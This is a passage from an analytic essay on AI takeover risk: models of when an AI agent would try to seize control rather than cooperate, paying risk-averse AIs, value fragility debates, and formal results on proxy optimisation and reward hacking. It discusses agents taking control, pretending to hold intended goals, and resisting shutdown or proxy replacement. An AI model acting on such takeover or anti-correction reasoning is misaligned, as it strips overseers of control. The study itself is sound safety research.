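Harris and simonsdsuo then banned the agents from occupying the same cell. This weakened the conflict between the short-sighted agents slightly, to −0.45, because both now did better by avoiding each other. It worsened the conflict between the far-sighted agents, also to −0.45. Agent A could now trap Agent H in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance, and its POWER was highest in the positions from which it could do this. The effect appeared rather suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9. Harris later commented that Agent A values having the option to block the corridor,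 but in this case would rather keep its own options open than limit Agent H's.

A related experiment on a nine-cell grid varied the share of draws in which the agents had identical goals, with unrelated goals in the rest. The correlation between their POWER rose from about −0.5 when their goals were always unrelated to 1 when they were always identical, and it passed zero when the correlation between the goals was about 0.2. This low threshold doesn't show that alignment is an easy target, because an agent that shares a person's goals exactly in one draw out of five is very different from one that always shares them slightly. The correlation between two agents' goals can also be high even when one agent's favourite outcome is the other's worst.

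These results show that unrelated goals can produce competition, but the set-up makes competition likely. Each agent's reward is a separate random number for every combination of the two agents' positions. Agent H's reward therefore depends as much on Agent A's position as on its own, and few human goals are like that. Agent H also can't change its policy in response to Agent A, and neither agent can offer the other anything.

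### Sharing the work and the resources

The best offer people can make depends on why the agent wants control. An agent with exactly the same values as people wants control only because people do the job less well. If people let the agent do the work under their direction, at its own rate of 1, cooperation is worth as much to it as control, so it has no incentive to take control for any e up to 0.5. But at e = 0.9, delegation raises the threshold only from 0.10 to 0.11. Delegation also gives the agent resources, which may improve its chances of taking control if its values are worse than people thought.

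An agent with a larger foreign weight wants something that people wouldn't produce, so they might give it a share of the resources to use as it likes. At e = 0.6 and with a 70% chance of success, the agent needs about 25% of all resources before it prefers cooperation. With an 80% chance it needs 50%, and with a 90% chance 75%. People gain even if they give up 75%, since an attempt by this agent to take control leaves them with nothing whether it succeeds or fails. But the resources they give it could improve its chances of taking the rest, which would further increase the share it needs.

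Keeping the agent cooperative takes far fewer resources if its foreign utility has diminishing returns. The next table gives the chance of success above which an agent with e = 0.9 would try to take control. It covers three cases, in which foreign utility is proportional to the share of all resources spent on it, grows with the square root of that share, or reaches its maximum at a 1% share.

| Foreign utility | No share offered | 1% offered | 10% offered |
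|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Square root | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Satisfied at 1% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Diminishing returns alone don't make the agent safer. Without an offer, the easily satisfied agent is as ready to take control as the others, because cooperation gives it almost none of what it mainly wants. If it is guaranteed 1% of the resources, it already has nearly everything it could gain by force. If it took control anyway, it would spend 1% on foreign value and 99% on intended value, so being easily satisfied also limits the damage it would do. This holds only if all of its foreign utility is satiable. If it had another foreign want that could never be fully satisfied, and that want outweighed the intended utility, it would spend the remaining 99% on that want.

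### Paying risk-averse agents

Developers could try to create diminishing returns on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources. An agent that maximises expected resources and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe will cooperate only if people offer it more than half the universe. People would lose a great deal by giving it that much, and the agent might not believe the offer.

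The proposed agent has constant absolute risk aversion. Its utility from wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

with α = 0.01 as the main example. Utility can never exceed 1, and $394 already gives 0.98. Suppose this agent has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and expects people to honour an offer of payment with a probability of only 51%. Forethought calculates that $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread out as a wage, with the agent discounting future payments at 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

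In general, if the agent expects to be paid with probability q and to succeed in taking control with probability p, the smallest payment that would make it cooperate is (1/α) ln(q/(q − p)). At q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, that is about $81. At q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, no payment is large enough, because the agent cares far more about the chance of getting something than about how much it gets. Forethought accepts that such deals won't restrain agents that are nearly certain of success. It hopes to make deals with less powerful agents first, such as paying them to reveal that they are misaligned or to do safety research.

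The degree of risk aversion doesn't have to be exact. With α at one millionth, the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for superintelligent work. If α is much higher than 0.01, the agent starts to prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger payment it might not receive.

Whether the agent cooperates depends on whether it believes it will be paid. It has reason to doubt this, because developers control most of what an AI system sees and other people will make it false offers. Forethought suggests that developers build a record of paying their systems and make their commitments public. Credibility also helps developers compete with offers from outsiders. A sufficiently risk-averse agent that thinks it has a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers will turn down what it thinks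 is a 50% chance of getting the whole universe from an outsider.

Risk aversion can also conflict with the intended values, because a strongly risk-averse agent may refuse a good gamble that people want it to take on their behalf. Forethought considers an agent that cares only about human welfare and has this kind of risk aversion about it. It might disobey an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because of a tiny risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. The proposal therefore recommends combining this kind of risk aversion with following instructions within limits, rather than with the goal of maximising welfare.

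Risk aversion learned from small gambles also may not hold when an agent has a real chance of taking control. In the online discussion *risk averse ais*, one of the proposal's authors wrote that he was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse. He claimed only that the chances were good enough to justify trying.

Early experiments give some support to that modest claim. Zhang and colleagues trained language models on low-stakes gambles and found that the models' risk aversion partly carried over to enormous stakes, according to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to one copy of a model, and trained a second copy to respond as the first did. They used four models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, and kept the test's menu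 of gambles with stated probabilities out of the training.

In one test question, the model has $70,000 and can choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, it loses the $70,000. The second gamble is worth far more on average, but the target agent takes the first because that gamble is less likely to lose everything. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of such questions, for example by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the original format did so between 46% and 57% of the time. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk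 aversion.

All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, without being trained to. This preference might discourage slow attempts to gain power, but it could also make a small wage spread over many years less attractive. The tests measured choices between hypothetical gambles and didn't give any model a real opportunity to take control.

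## The claim that small errors in values are disastrous

An agent that takes control might have values that are nearly right. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that this could still lead to a future with "almost nothing of worth". To avoid that, the goals that shape the future would have to inherit human morals in reliable detail, along with the standards by which people revise their morals. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and aims he couldn't understand, but he thought that only goals descended from human ones would lead there. Other goals, he thought, would very probably lead to something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips.

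### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence of the claim would take him back through most of his earlier posts, but the core argument is short and starts from the premise that human values have many parts. *Complexity of value* supports this premise with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which begins with life, consciousness, activity, health, strength and pleasure. The premise matters because if human values were simple to write down, it might be easy to build an agent that shared them, even though agents with other goals are possible.

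The next step in the argument is that leaving out a single part of human values can change which future scores highest. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to repeat the same thing. It would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value human feelings without caring what they are about, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't quite sure this last case is possible.) He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important of the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's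 expected value.

The last premise is that strong optimisation reaches the highest-scoring future. A weak agent without boredom might still live a varied life because it couldn't work out which experience was best or produce it on demand, but a powerful agent could do both.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored. He thinks the opposite view, that an agent must seek novelty because it would otherwise never learn anything, confuses final goals with instrumental ones. An agent that wants the best experience has reason to try different ones only until it is fairly sure which is best. If it has a thousand days and the search takes fifty, it will spend the other 950 repeating what it found. Rivals or a changing environment would make exploration useful for longer, but the agent would still explore only where doing so helped it reach its goal. Yudkowsky sees people's desire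 for some novelty for its own sake as a quirk of human evolution.

### Missing values and wrong weights

In all three of Yudkowsky's cases, a value is missing. A small model shows how much this differs from giving a value slightly too little weight. Suppose an agent divides a fixed stock of resources between pleasure and variety, and people care equally about both. The table scores the divisions chosen by an agent that puts 40% of the weight on variety and by one that puts none on it. The scores are by human standards, and the best possible division scores 1.

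| How pleasure and variety combine | Variety has 40% of the weight | Variety is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each is worthless without the other | 0.98 | 0 |
| They add up, with diminishing returns | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| They add up, in proportion to resources | 1 | 1 |

(The first row multiplies the square roots of the two shares, with the agent's weights as exponents in its own version. The second row adds the square roots, and the third adds the shares.)

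Giving a value the wrong weight does little harm in any row. Leaving out variety destroys everything only if pleasure is worthless without it. Yudkowsky's examples belong in the top row, because he thinks a perfect moment repeated for ever is worth almost nothing. Someone who thinks endless bliss would still be very good, though not as good as varied bliss, would choose the second row. The claim that one omission ruins the future therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about how values combine, however powerful the agent is.

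Wrong weights can do far more harm when the agent also wants something that people don't care about. In the earlier model of an agent with a foreign utility, a slight change in the weights was enough to lose everything after a successful takeover.

An agent might also have the right value in the right amount, but a slightly wrong concept of it. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky at times suggests this is just as dangerous. An agent that maximised a slightly altered specification of worthwhile happiness would produce much less of value than one that maximised the exact specification. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it, and a variant called "extremal Goodhart" is the closest thing to a formal argument for this claim that Carlsmith has seen.

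Suppose a host judges dinner parties by how much the guests laugh. At ordinary parties, more laughter usually means a better evening, so the host does well to choose guests and a menu that will produce it. But a host who searched through every possible arrangement of the room might fill it with laughing gas. Similarly, a proxy may track the intended utility function among familiar outcomes but not among the vastly larger set that a superintelligent agent could reach. If the connection disappears completely, a top score on the proxy gives no information about the intended score, and one should expect roughly the value of a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

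Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why a proxy's connection to the intended function breaks. A proxy close to that function at every outcome couldn't fail this way, so the argument requires a large error somewhere and a search that finds it. Even then, the connection could weaken without disappearing. The conclusion also depends on what people value. Someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering may be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks, since neither contains any.

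### Grace's objection

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value is lost when one of its components is removed entirely. By the same argument, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal face. Yet networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, a mistake children make when drawing from memory. Grace shows eight unselected generated faces with no glaring faults, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks that leaving out boredom, one of Yudkowsky's examples, is likewise a mistake made by a person writing down human values from memory. Doing that seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009 than it does now.

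Grace calls the distance between an agent's learned goals and human goals d, and considers what could make it large. One cause is a limited number of training examples, which more data would help with. Another is that training might produce an agent with quite different goals that pretends to have the intended ones until it is free to act. Its goals could be almost anything, so this would be a large error, and the danger is clear without a theory of fragility. If developers avoid this, she finds it plausible that d would be very small. She can't describe a slight difference that would remain after a lot of training and be catastrophic. An agent might have a slightly different concept of justice, for instance, or value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, and neither sounds like a disaster to her.

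Critics of the comparison with faces point out that a face generator produces typical faces rather than searching for the most face-like image possible. When researchers have optimised an image to activate parts of a network as strongly as possible, the result has often been full of noise and meaningless fine patterns. Generated faces are good evidence that networks can learn a detailed concept without dropping a whole component, but much weaker evidence about whether people would like the outcome that scores highest on a learned concept of the good.

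A reviewer of an earlier version of Grace's objections replied that the two sides were often discussing different claims. On this view, fragility is how much worse the outcome gets, by human standards, when one changes something about the system at the start. This depends on what one changes and on the process that follows. For example, one could change the utility function of an expected-utility maximiser, or the data from which a network learns human values.

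The same flawed proxy can also lead to different results in different agents. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest score, while a quantiliser picks at random from, say, the top 1% of ordinary plans. A quantilising host in the earlier example would probably give the guests a cheerful evening, because very few ordinary plans involve laughing gas. If an agent lets people correct it, they may be able to fix an error before it does much damage. When agents gain influence gradually, the outcome depends largely on whether people can correct errors as fast as that influence grows.

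Yudkowsky's essay is about whatever ends up steering the future, which could be people, an aligned agent or something else. As the reviewer also pointed out, it doesn't claim that anyone will build a maximiser with a nearly perfect copy of human values. If nothing connected to human values steers the future, nobody should expect it to be optimised for those values. Concluding that it would contain "almost nothing of worth" takes a further premise, that good lives need resources and agents with most other goals would use those resources for something else. This premise is plausible for agents indifferent to people, but it doesn't cover agents whose values are only slightly wrong, which are the ones Grace has in mind.

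### Other people's values

Grace's other main objection is based on differences between people's values. If some of those differences would remain after unlimited reflection, human values cover a range. Grace argues that a future run by an agent with values in that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by other people. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on arbitrary details of how they reflected, so a slightly misaligned agent could have the same values as some version of that person.

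Carlsmith draws a more disturbing lesson from the same fact. The extremal Goodhart argument, as he states it, should apply between people too, because it sets no minimum on how much two agents must differ. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each might see the other's future as a radical loss. Some of Carlsmith's friends are happy with the idea of repeating one perfect experience forever, or of living in a machine that simulates a good life, though their ideal futures would be worthless by Yudkowsky's standards.

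But this threat depends on two separate claims. The first, value fragility, is that strongly optimising for even slightly wrong values would be disastrous. The second is that people who start with slightly different desires and convictions would still disagree after careful reflection. If reflection brings most people to the same values, fragility needn't divide them. If they still disagree but value isn't fragile, each may find the others' ideal futures quite good. People would see almost everyone else's ideal future as nearly worthless only if both claims hold strongly.

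Carlsmith calls the hope of strong convergence a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. Yudkowsky has argued that reality corrects false beliefs but not values, so an AI system that resolves its inner conflicts could end up with any of a huge number of consistent goals. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to people too. People start out more like each other than like AI systems, but nobody has shown that they are alike enough to converge. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning leads each person to trust nobody else with great power, or even their own future self, who might have changed slightly after reading a book. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion, and thinks many people would use such power to create something far better than a world of paperclips.

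The comparison with people counts against the strongest version of the fragility argument, in which any small difference in values is ruinous, but doesn't refute it. Anyone who holds that version has to accept that a future shaped by a kind and thoughtful neighbour would be almost worthless, unless they can show that their values and the neighbour's would converge. Most people would rather give up the strong version. Someone could consistently accept the conclusion, though, and the argument would then apply to people as well as to AI.

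A weaker version of the claim survives, because an agent could differ from people in a way that people hardly ever differ from each other. Suppose there are ten values, each worthless without the others, and a person gives each a weight of 10%. A neighbour gives five of them 12% and the other five 8%. An agent leaves one value out and splits its weight equally among the other nine. The neighbour's weights and the agent's weights each differ from the person's by a total of 20 percentage points. Yet by the person's standards, the neighbour's best future scores 0.98 and the agent's scores 0. The range of human disagreement is therefore a useful guide only to errors of the kind that people make.

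Fragility can also give an agent more reason to take control from people. If slightly different values make each side's ideal future nearly worthless to the other, the agent gets little from cooperating. But this may hold in only one direction. For example, an agent that wants at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied by a future that maximises paperclips, while a paperclip maximiser would get almost nothing from a future with only one.

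### When many agents share power

People with different values mostly live together without disaster, which Carlsmith attributes partly to checks and balances. No one has ever had unlimited power, so we haven't seen what people would do with it. On this view, much of the danger from small errors in values depends on assuming that a single agent has unlimited power.

Sharing power helps most clearly when someone with the right values gets a share. Suppose a hundred agents are equally strong and only one has a given person's values. If a random agent took everything, the person could expect 1% of the best possible result. If the agents divide the resources equally, the person still gets 1% when value is proportional to resources. But the person gets 10% when value grows with the square root of resources, and everything they want when a 1% share is enough to satisfy them.

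If none of the agents shares the person's values, the person gets nothing under this calculation. Carlsmith imagines staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers fighting and trading with each other, and doubts that this would be much better than one paperclip maximiser. The agents might also bargain, agree on a common plan, and carry it out as efficiently as a single agent would. Some goals are compatible. Grace mentions a person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both, although the two people would still compete if there wasn't enough energy for both projects.

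A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that the same worry would apply to ordinary population growth, which also fills the world with people whose values differ from one's own and reduces each person's share of power. The reader doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. This is a good reply to the claim that every additional powerful agent with different values makes things worse. But it depends on the newcomers being people one can trade with and live alongside, and the reader grants that AI systems might be warlike or form a coalition against humans. Carlsmith thinks good values need enough power behind them to be protected, but not all the power. If AI systems became so strong that people had nothing to offer them or threaten them with, a balance of power among the AI systems wouldn't protect people.

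### An agent that cares a little about people

People might still survive without power if the agents cared about them even slightly, because keeping people comfortable would take so little. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose an agent puts a weight w on people's welfare and 1 − w on a foreign goal proportional to resources, and people can live well on a share s of everything the agent could use. Sparing that share costs the agent (1 − w)s and gains it w, so it leaves people well off whenever

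w/(1 − w) > s.

With s at one billionth, a weight of about one billionth is enough.

Some writers think an agent would probably care at least this much. If its preferences are a messy collection, there are many chances for one of them to be kind, and such slight kindness would hardly put the agent at a disadvantage against rivals. Systems that learn from human writing may also pick up some human kindness, and developers train them further to be considerate.

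Others reply that the agent would give up more than sunlight by leaving people alone. People might build a rival agent or interfere in some other way, and working around them could delay the agent's expansion. If leaving people alone raised the agent's risk of losing everything by one in a million, w would have to be about one millionth, a thousand times larger than before. That is still a tiny weight, so what the agent gives up matters most if it doesn't care about people at all.

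A more serious difficulty is that the agent would need the right kind of kindness. According to *Niceness is unnatural*, human kindness is detailed and depends on the situation, as one might expect of something evolution produced only because it tended to accompany reproductive success. A very different mind would fill in the details differently, and people might not recognise the result as kindness. An agent that cared about "people" in the abstract might take apart the existing ones and build others it liked better. Most people would never do this to their friends, even with unlimited power, but that restraint is one of the details the agent would have to share.

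The argument from messy preferences also applies to unkind preferences. An agent might put a weight of one hundred-millionth on people's welfare and ten times that weight on learning how they respond to stress. Either weight is large enough for the agent to keep people alive, but because the second is larger, it might keep them in a laboratory to study them.

An agent could avoid many of these problems if it cared about how things go by people's own standards. It wouldn't need a complete list of what makes a human life good, because it could find out what people want and would want after reflection. It would still have to understand "by people's own standards" roughly as they do, and avoid changing their wishes to make them easier to satisfy. Training on human language makes such a goal more likely than it would be if the goal were drawn at random. It's hard to say how much more likely, because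 the same training could produce an agent that understands kindness but gives it no weight.

Even an agent with the right kind of slight kindness might use only a billionth of its resources for people. Everyone on Earth would be comfortable, so someone who mainly wants good lives for those now alive would lose little. But someone who values a future in proportion to the resources devoted to what they care about would lose nearly everything, as Yudkowsky predicted.

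## How much error the formal models allow

Yudkowsky and his critics argued mostly from examples. Several researchers have since used mathematical models to specify exactly how a proxy differs from the intended utility function and derive the worst possible result. The losses they derive range from a fraction of one per cent to total loss, largely because they measure the proxy's closeness to the intended function in different ways.

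### When the proxy leaves out a value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a proxy that leaves out something people care about, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. In its model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that matters to people. People's utility rises with every attribute. So does a cost function, which rules out some states because resources are limited. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's proxy rises with some attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, and the agent moves the world step by step towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

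If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower that attribute slightly, which would free resources without reducing the proxy score. It could then use those resources to increase an attribute the proxy rewards. The score would rise, so the state wouldn't be final.

The philosopher Neth illustrates this in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. People's utility is x + y, the agent can reach any state where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, utility rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25,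 even though the agent ignored beauty.

The floor on beauty limits the damage in this example. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it there to gain less than 0.08 units of happiness, and the total would be about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation will end at or below that level if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough.

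This holds exactly when the model meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns and gains that require ever larger sacrifices tend to produce this condition, because trades that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being so. The condition can fail when attributes trade at a constant rate. In another of Neth's examples, giving up one unit of x always yields one unit of y, people value y twice as much as x, and the proxy rewards only y. The agent sacrifices as much x as it can, which is what people would want.

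Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also computed an example in which a system recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy can include only two of these. Whichever two it includes, total utility rises at first and eventually falls below its starting level.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that people will lose anything, because the floors may be high enough to protect them. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Such a limit keeps losses from growing without bound, but an agent can still sacrifice everything its proxy ignores.

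Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It requires that some attribute the proxy ignores is above its floor today, and that every reachable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. If so, an agent that fully optimises the proxy leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications and ignores their significance. Its papers have some significance now, and no number of extra papers would make up for losing all of it. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best reachable states keep some ignored attribute above its floor. It implies that the agent will miss those states, but not that it will make things worse than they are today.

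Actual Balance is plausible for many things that a metric leaves out, though it comes close to assuming the conclusion. It also concerns only whether the result is worse, not how much worse. Neth gives an example with a bounded utility function, 1/(1 + exp(−t)), where t is the total of happiness and beauty and scores range from 0 to 1. The agent still ends up with no beauty, but its final state scores 0.986, close to the best state's 0.999. So to judge how bad an omission is, we need to know how much people value the differences between states, as well as how they rank them.

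### Limiting impact and replacing the proxy

In this model, the agent does harm by taking resources away from ignored attributes. If it had to leave those attributes as they were, every gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain. In the example that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, an agent that must keep beauty at 3 can raise happiness to about 3.58, so the total rises to 6.58 instead of falling to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see this as a theoretical reason to limit an agent's impact on the world, but they acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent leave alone many attributes that nobody has listed.

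Another remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This achieves nothing if the agent can do anything that raises its score. In the worst case, the agent destroys a huge amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can react, so people do best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces ignored attributes only to free resources for rewarded ones.

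People can then choose a proxy made up of the attributes that currently give them the most extra utility per unit of cost. As long as the world stays close to its present state, any gain on this proxy is a gain in utility, because the agent is moving resources to uses that people value more. As the rewarded attributes grow, further increases matter less, and people have to choose a new proxy before the trade turns against them. People can also combine this with a limit on impact. If each new proxy covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest extra utility per unit of cost, and the agent holds all the others constant, the world converges on the best reachable state. (This also assumes that utility and cost are smooth functions, with no increasing returns in utility and no falling marginal costs.)

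Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters in every state. If they could do that, it isn't clear why they would use a proxy. Neth suggests a less ambitious strategy, "chill optimization", in which people only have to notice when things are getting worse and stop the agent. Even this can be difficult, because harm may appear late or have other causes.

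Replacing the proxy works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from intervening. But an agent with a fixed proxy and a long horizon has a reason to stop people from replacing the proxy, as Bostrom argued about goals in general. So this remedy for errors in values works only if people have already dealt with one form of power-seeking.

### When the proxy is right about most states

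A proxy can include everything people care about and still be badly wrong about a few states. In the earlier railway junction example, the proxy matched human values in three of the four states but gave the crash a score of 1.0. Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test of agreement must be to rule out proxies like this.

In this model, an optimiser is a rule that takes a target function, a starting probability for each state and an amount of optimising power k, and produces new probabilities. At k = 0, the probabilities don't change. As k rises, the average score on the target never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with scores close to the highest available.

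One example is the Boltzmann optimiser. It multiplies the starting probability of each state x by exp(k·g(x)), where g is the target, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies it to the junction, with all four states equally likely at the start.

| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash with the proxy as target | Average human value with the proxy as target | Average human value with human values as target |
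|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if, as optimising power grows without limit, the average human value approaches the lowest possible level for every optimiser and every starting distribution. This definition is strict enough to exclude some proxies that few people would want to use. For example, if the proxy had scored the crash at 0.9, the same as both trains going straight, some optimisers would have crashed the trains and others would not, so the proxy would not count as catastrophic.

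Suppose the test limits the share of states on which the proxy and human values differ. If people value some states more than others but consider none perfect, any test that allows even one wrong state allows a catastrophic proxy. One such proxy gives a score of 1 to the state people like least (the crash, in the junction example) and matches human values on every other state.

The test can be looser if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy then has to lower the scores of all those states as well. For example, if 20 of 100 states are perfect and people assign at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy must give the wrong score to at least 21 states. But the test may have to become far stricter as the number of states grows. A junction with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 states, and if none of them is perfect, the test has to detect a single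 wrong score among them.

In worlds that vary continuously, no test of this kind can rule out every catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues represent a state as a list of coordinates between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of atoms in a box. Their test draws states at random and requires that the proxy rarely differs from human values by more than a set amount. They prove that some catastrophic proxy will pass, however small that amount is and however rare larger differences must be.

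The proof adds a thin spike to the human value function. Suppose the world has a single coordinate x, which runs from 0 to 1, and its human value is simply x. The proxy is 0.99x nearly everywhere, but it rises sharply to 1 at x = 0, within the last thousandth of the range. It is wrong by more than 0.01 in fewer than one state in a thousand, so a thousand random checks would miss the spike more than a third of the time. A powerful enough optimiser still moves the world to x = 0, the worst state, because the proxy is highest there. More checks would probably find this spike, but they could miss a thinner one.

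### The right values in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that rises with every attribute people care about, as human values do, but may trade the attributes off differently. Unlike the proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, it omits none of these attributes. The state that scores highest on such a proxy always lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where one attribute can rise only if another falls, but it could lie anywhere along that frontier.

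In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a limited budget and cares about the number of meals served and the satisfaction of the customers. Cheaper ingredients mean more meals but less satisfaction. Every point on the frontier maximizes some proxy of this kind. At one of these points, the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. Knowing that the agent cares about both attributes therefore guarantees only that the result will be no worse than the frontier point people like least.

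How bad that point is depends on what people want. Suppose meals and satisfaction each run from 0 to 1, the agent can reach any combination whose squares add up to at most 1, and the owner values the sum of the two. The best state has about 0.71 of each, for a total of 1.41. With 1 for meals and 0 for satisfaction, the total is 1, or 71% of the best. An owner who thought meals nobody enjoyed were nearly worthless would lose almost all the possible value at the same point. Even then, a closed restaurant would be worse, with neither meals nor satisfaction. Cross and colleagues show that a fully catastrophic proxy of this kind is possible only if the set of reachable states has an unusual shape.

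This measure of closeness also sets no limit on how wrong the trade-offs can be. In the example of the owner who values the sum, a proxy that gives satisfaction half its proper weight loses 5% of the best result, and one that gives it a tenth of its proper weight loses 23%. The theorem allows severe losses because it allows extreme weights, so it doesn't refute Grace's view that an agent that valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy would do little harm.

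### A small error everywhere

The most reassuring result comes from Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They consider agents with several kinds of imperfection, including a slightly wrong utility function. At each time step, the intended function gives a utility between 0 and 1, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's function has error ε if it never differs from the intended one by more than ε at any step of any possible history. If the agent maximises its own function perfectly, then by the intended function it loses at most

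2ε/(1 − γ)

in total expected discounted utility, where γ is the discount factor.

The proof is short. The agent's estimate of any policy's value is wrong by at most ε for the present step, γε for the next, γ²ε for the one after, and so on, which adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent might overrate the policy it chooses by that amount and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so its choice can be worse than the best by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

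With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a highest possible total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With γ = 0.999, it is at most 2 out of 1,000. A longer horizon therefore increases the greatest possible loss, but that loss remains 0.2% of the highest possible total.

No smaller limit would hold for every case, and random errors don't necessarily cause much less loss. In one example, each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by ε, no score can exceed 1, and the expected loss is still a quarter of the limit.

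The limit applies however powerful the agent is. The agent can still take control, but the expected result must then be almost as good as the best available, measured by the intended utility function. The agent's own utility function also has to be nearly right about possible histories in which the agent takes control.

The agent must also optimise well. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose values are exactly right but whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε in total discounted utility. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so the agent might rewrite itself into one that will later lose as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this loss could, in the worst case, reach the maximum of 100 after about 1,150 steps. An agent that optimises perfectly for slightly wrong values doesn't deteriorate in this way, because it would judge such a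 rewrite to be bad by its own nearly correct values.

An error of 0.001 is also small only relative to the whole scale. If a score of 1 represents a galaxy full of good lives, everything on Earth might be worth less than 0.001, and an agent within the limit could sacrifice all of it. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would therefore need a different scale and a much smaller error.

### Proxies that never rank policies wrongly

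A stricter requirement is that improving the proxy score should never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward function. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, it isn't hackable, because cleaning a higher-scoring set of rooms is never worth less to the owner than cleaning a lower-scoring one. If it rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much.

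The first proxy is safe only if the robot cannot choose at random. If it could, a 50% chance of cleaning the attic would score higher on that proxy than cleaning the kitchen for certain, although the owner would prefer the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when policies can choose at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does or scores them all the same. Other unhackable proxies exist when the choice is between a finite number of policies.

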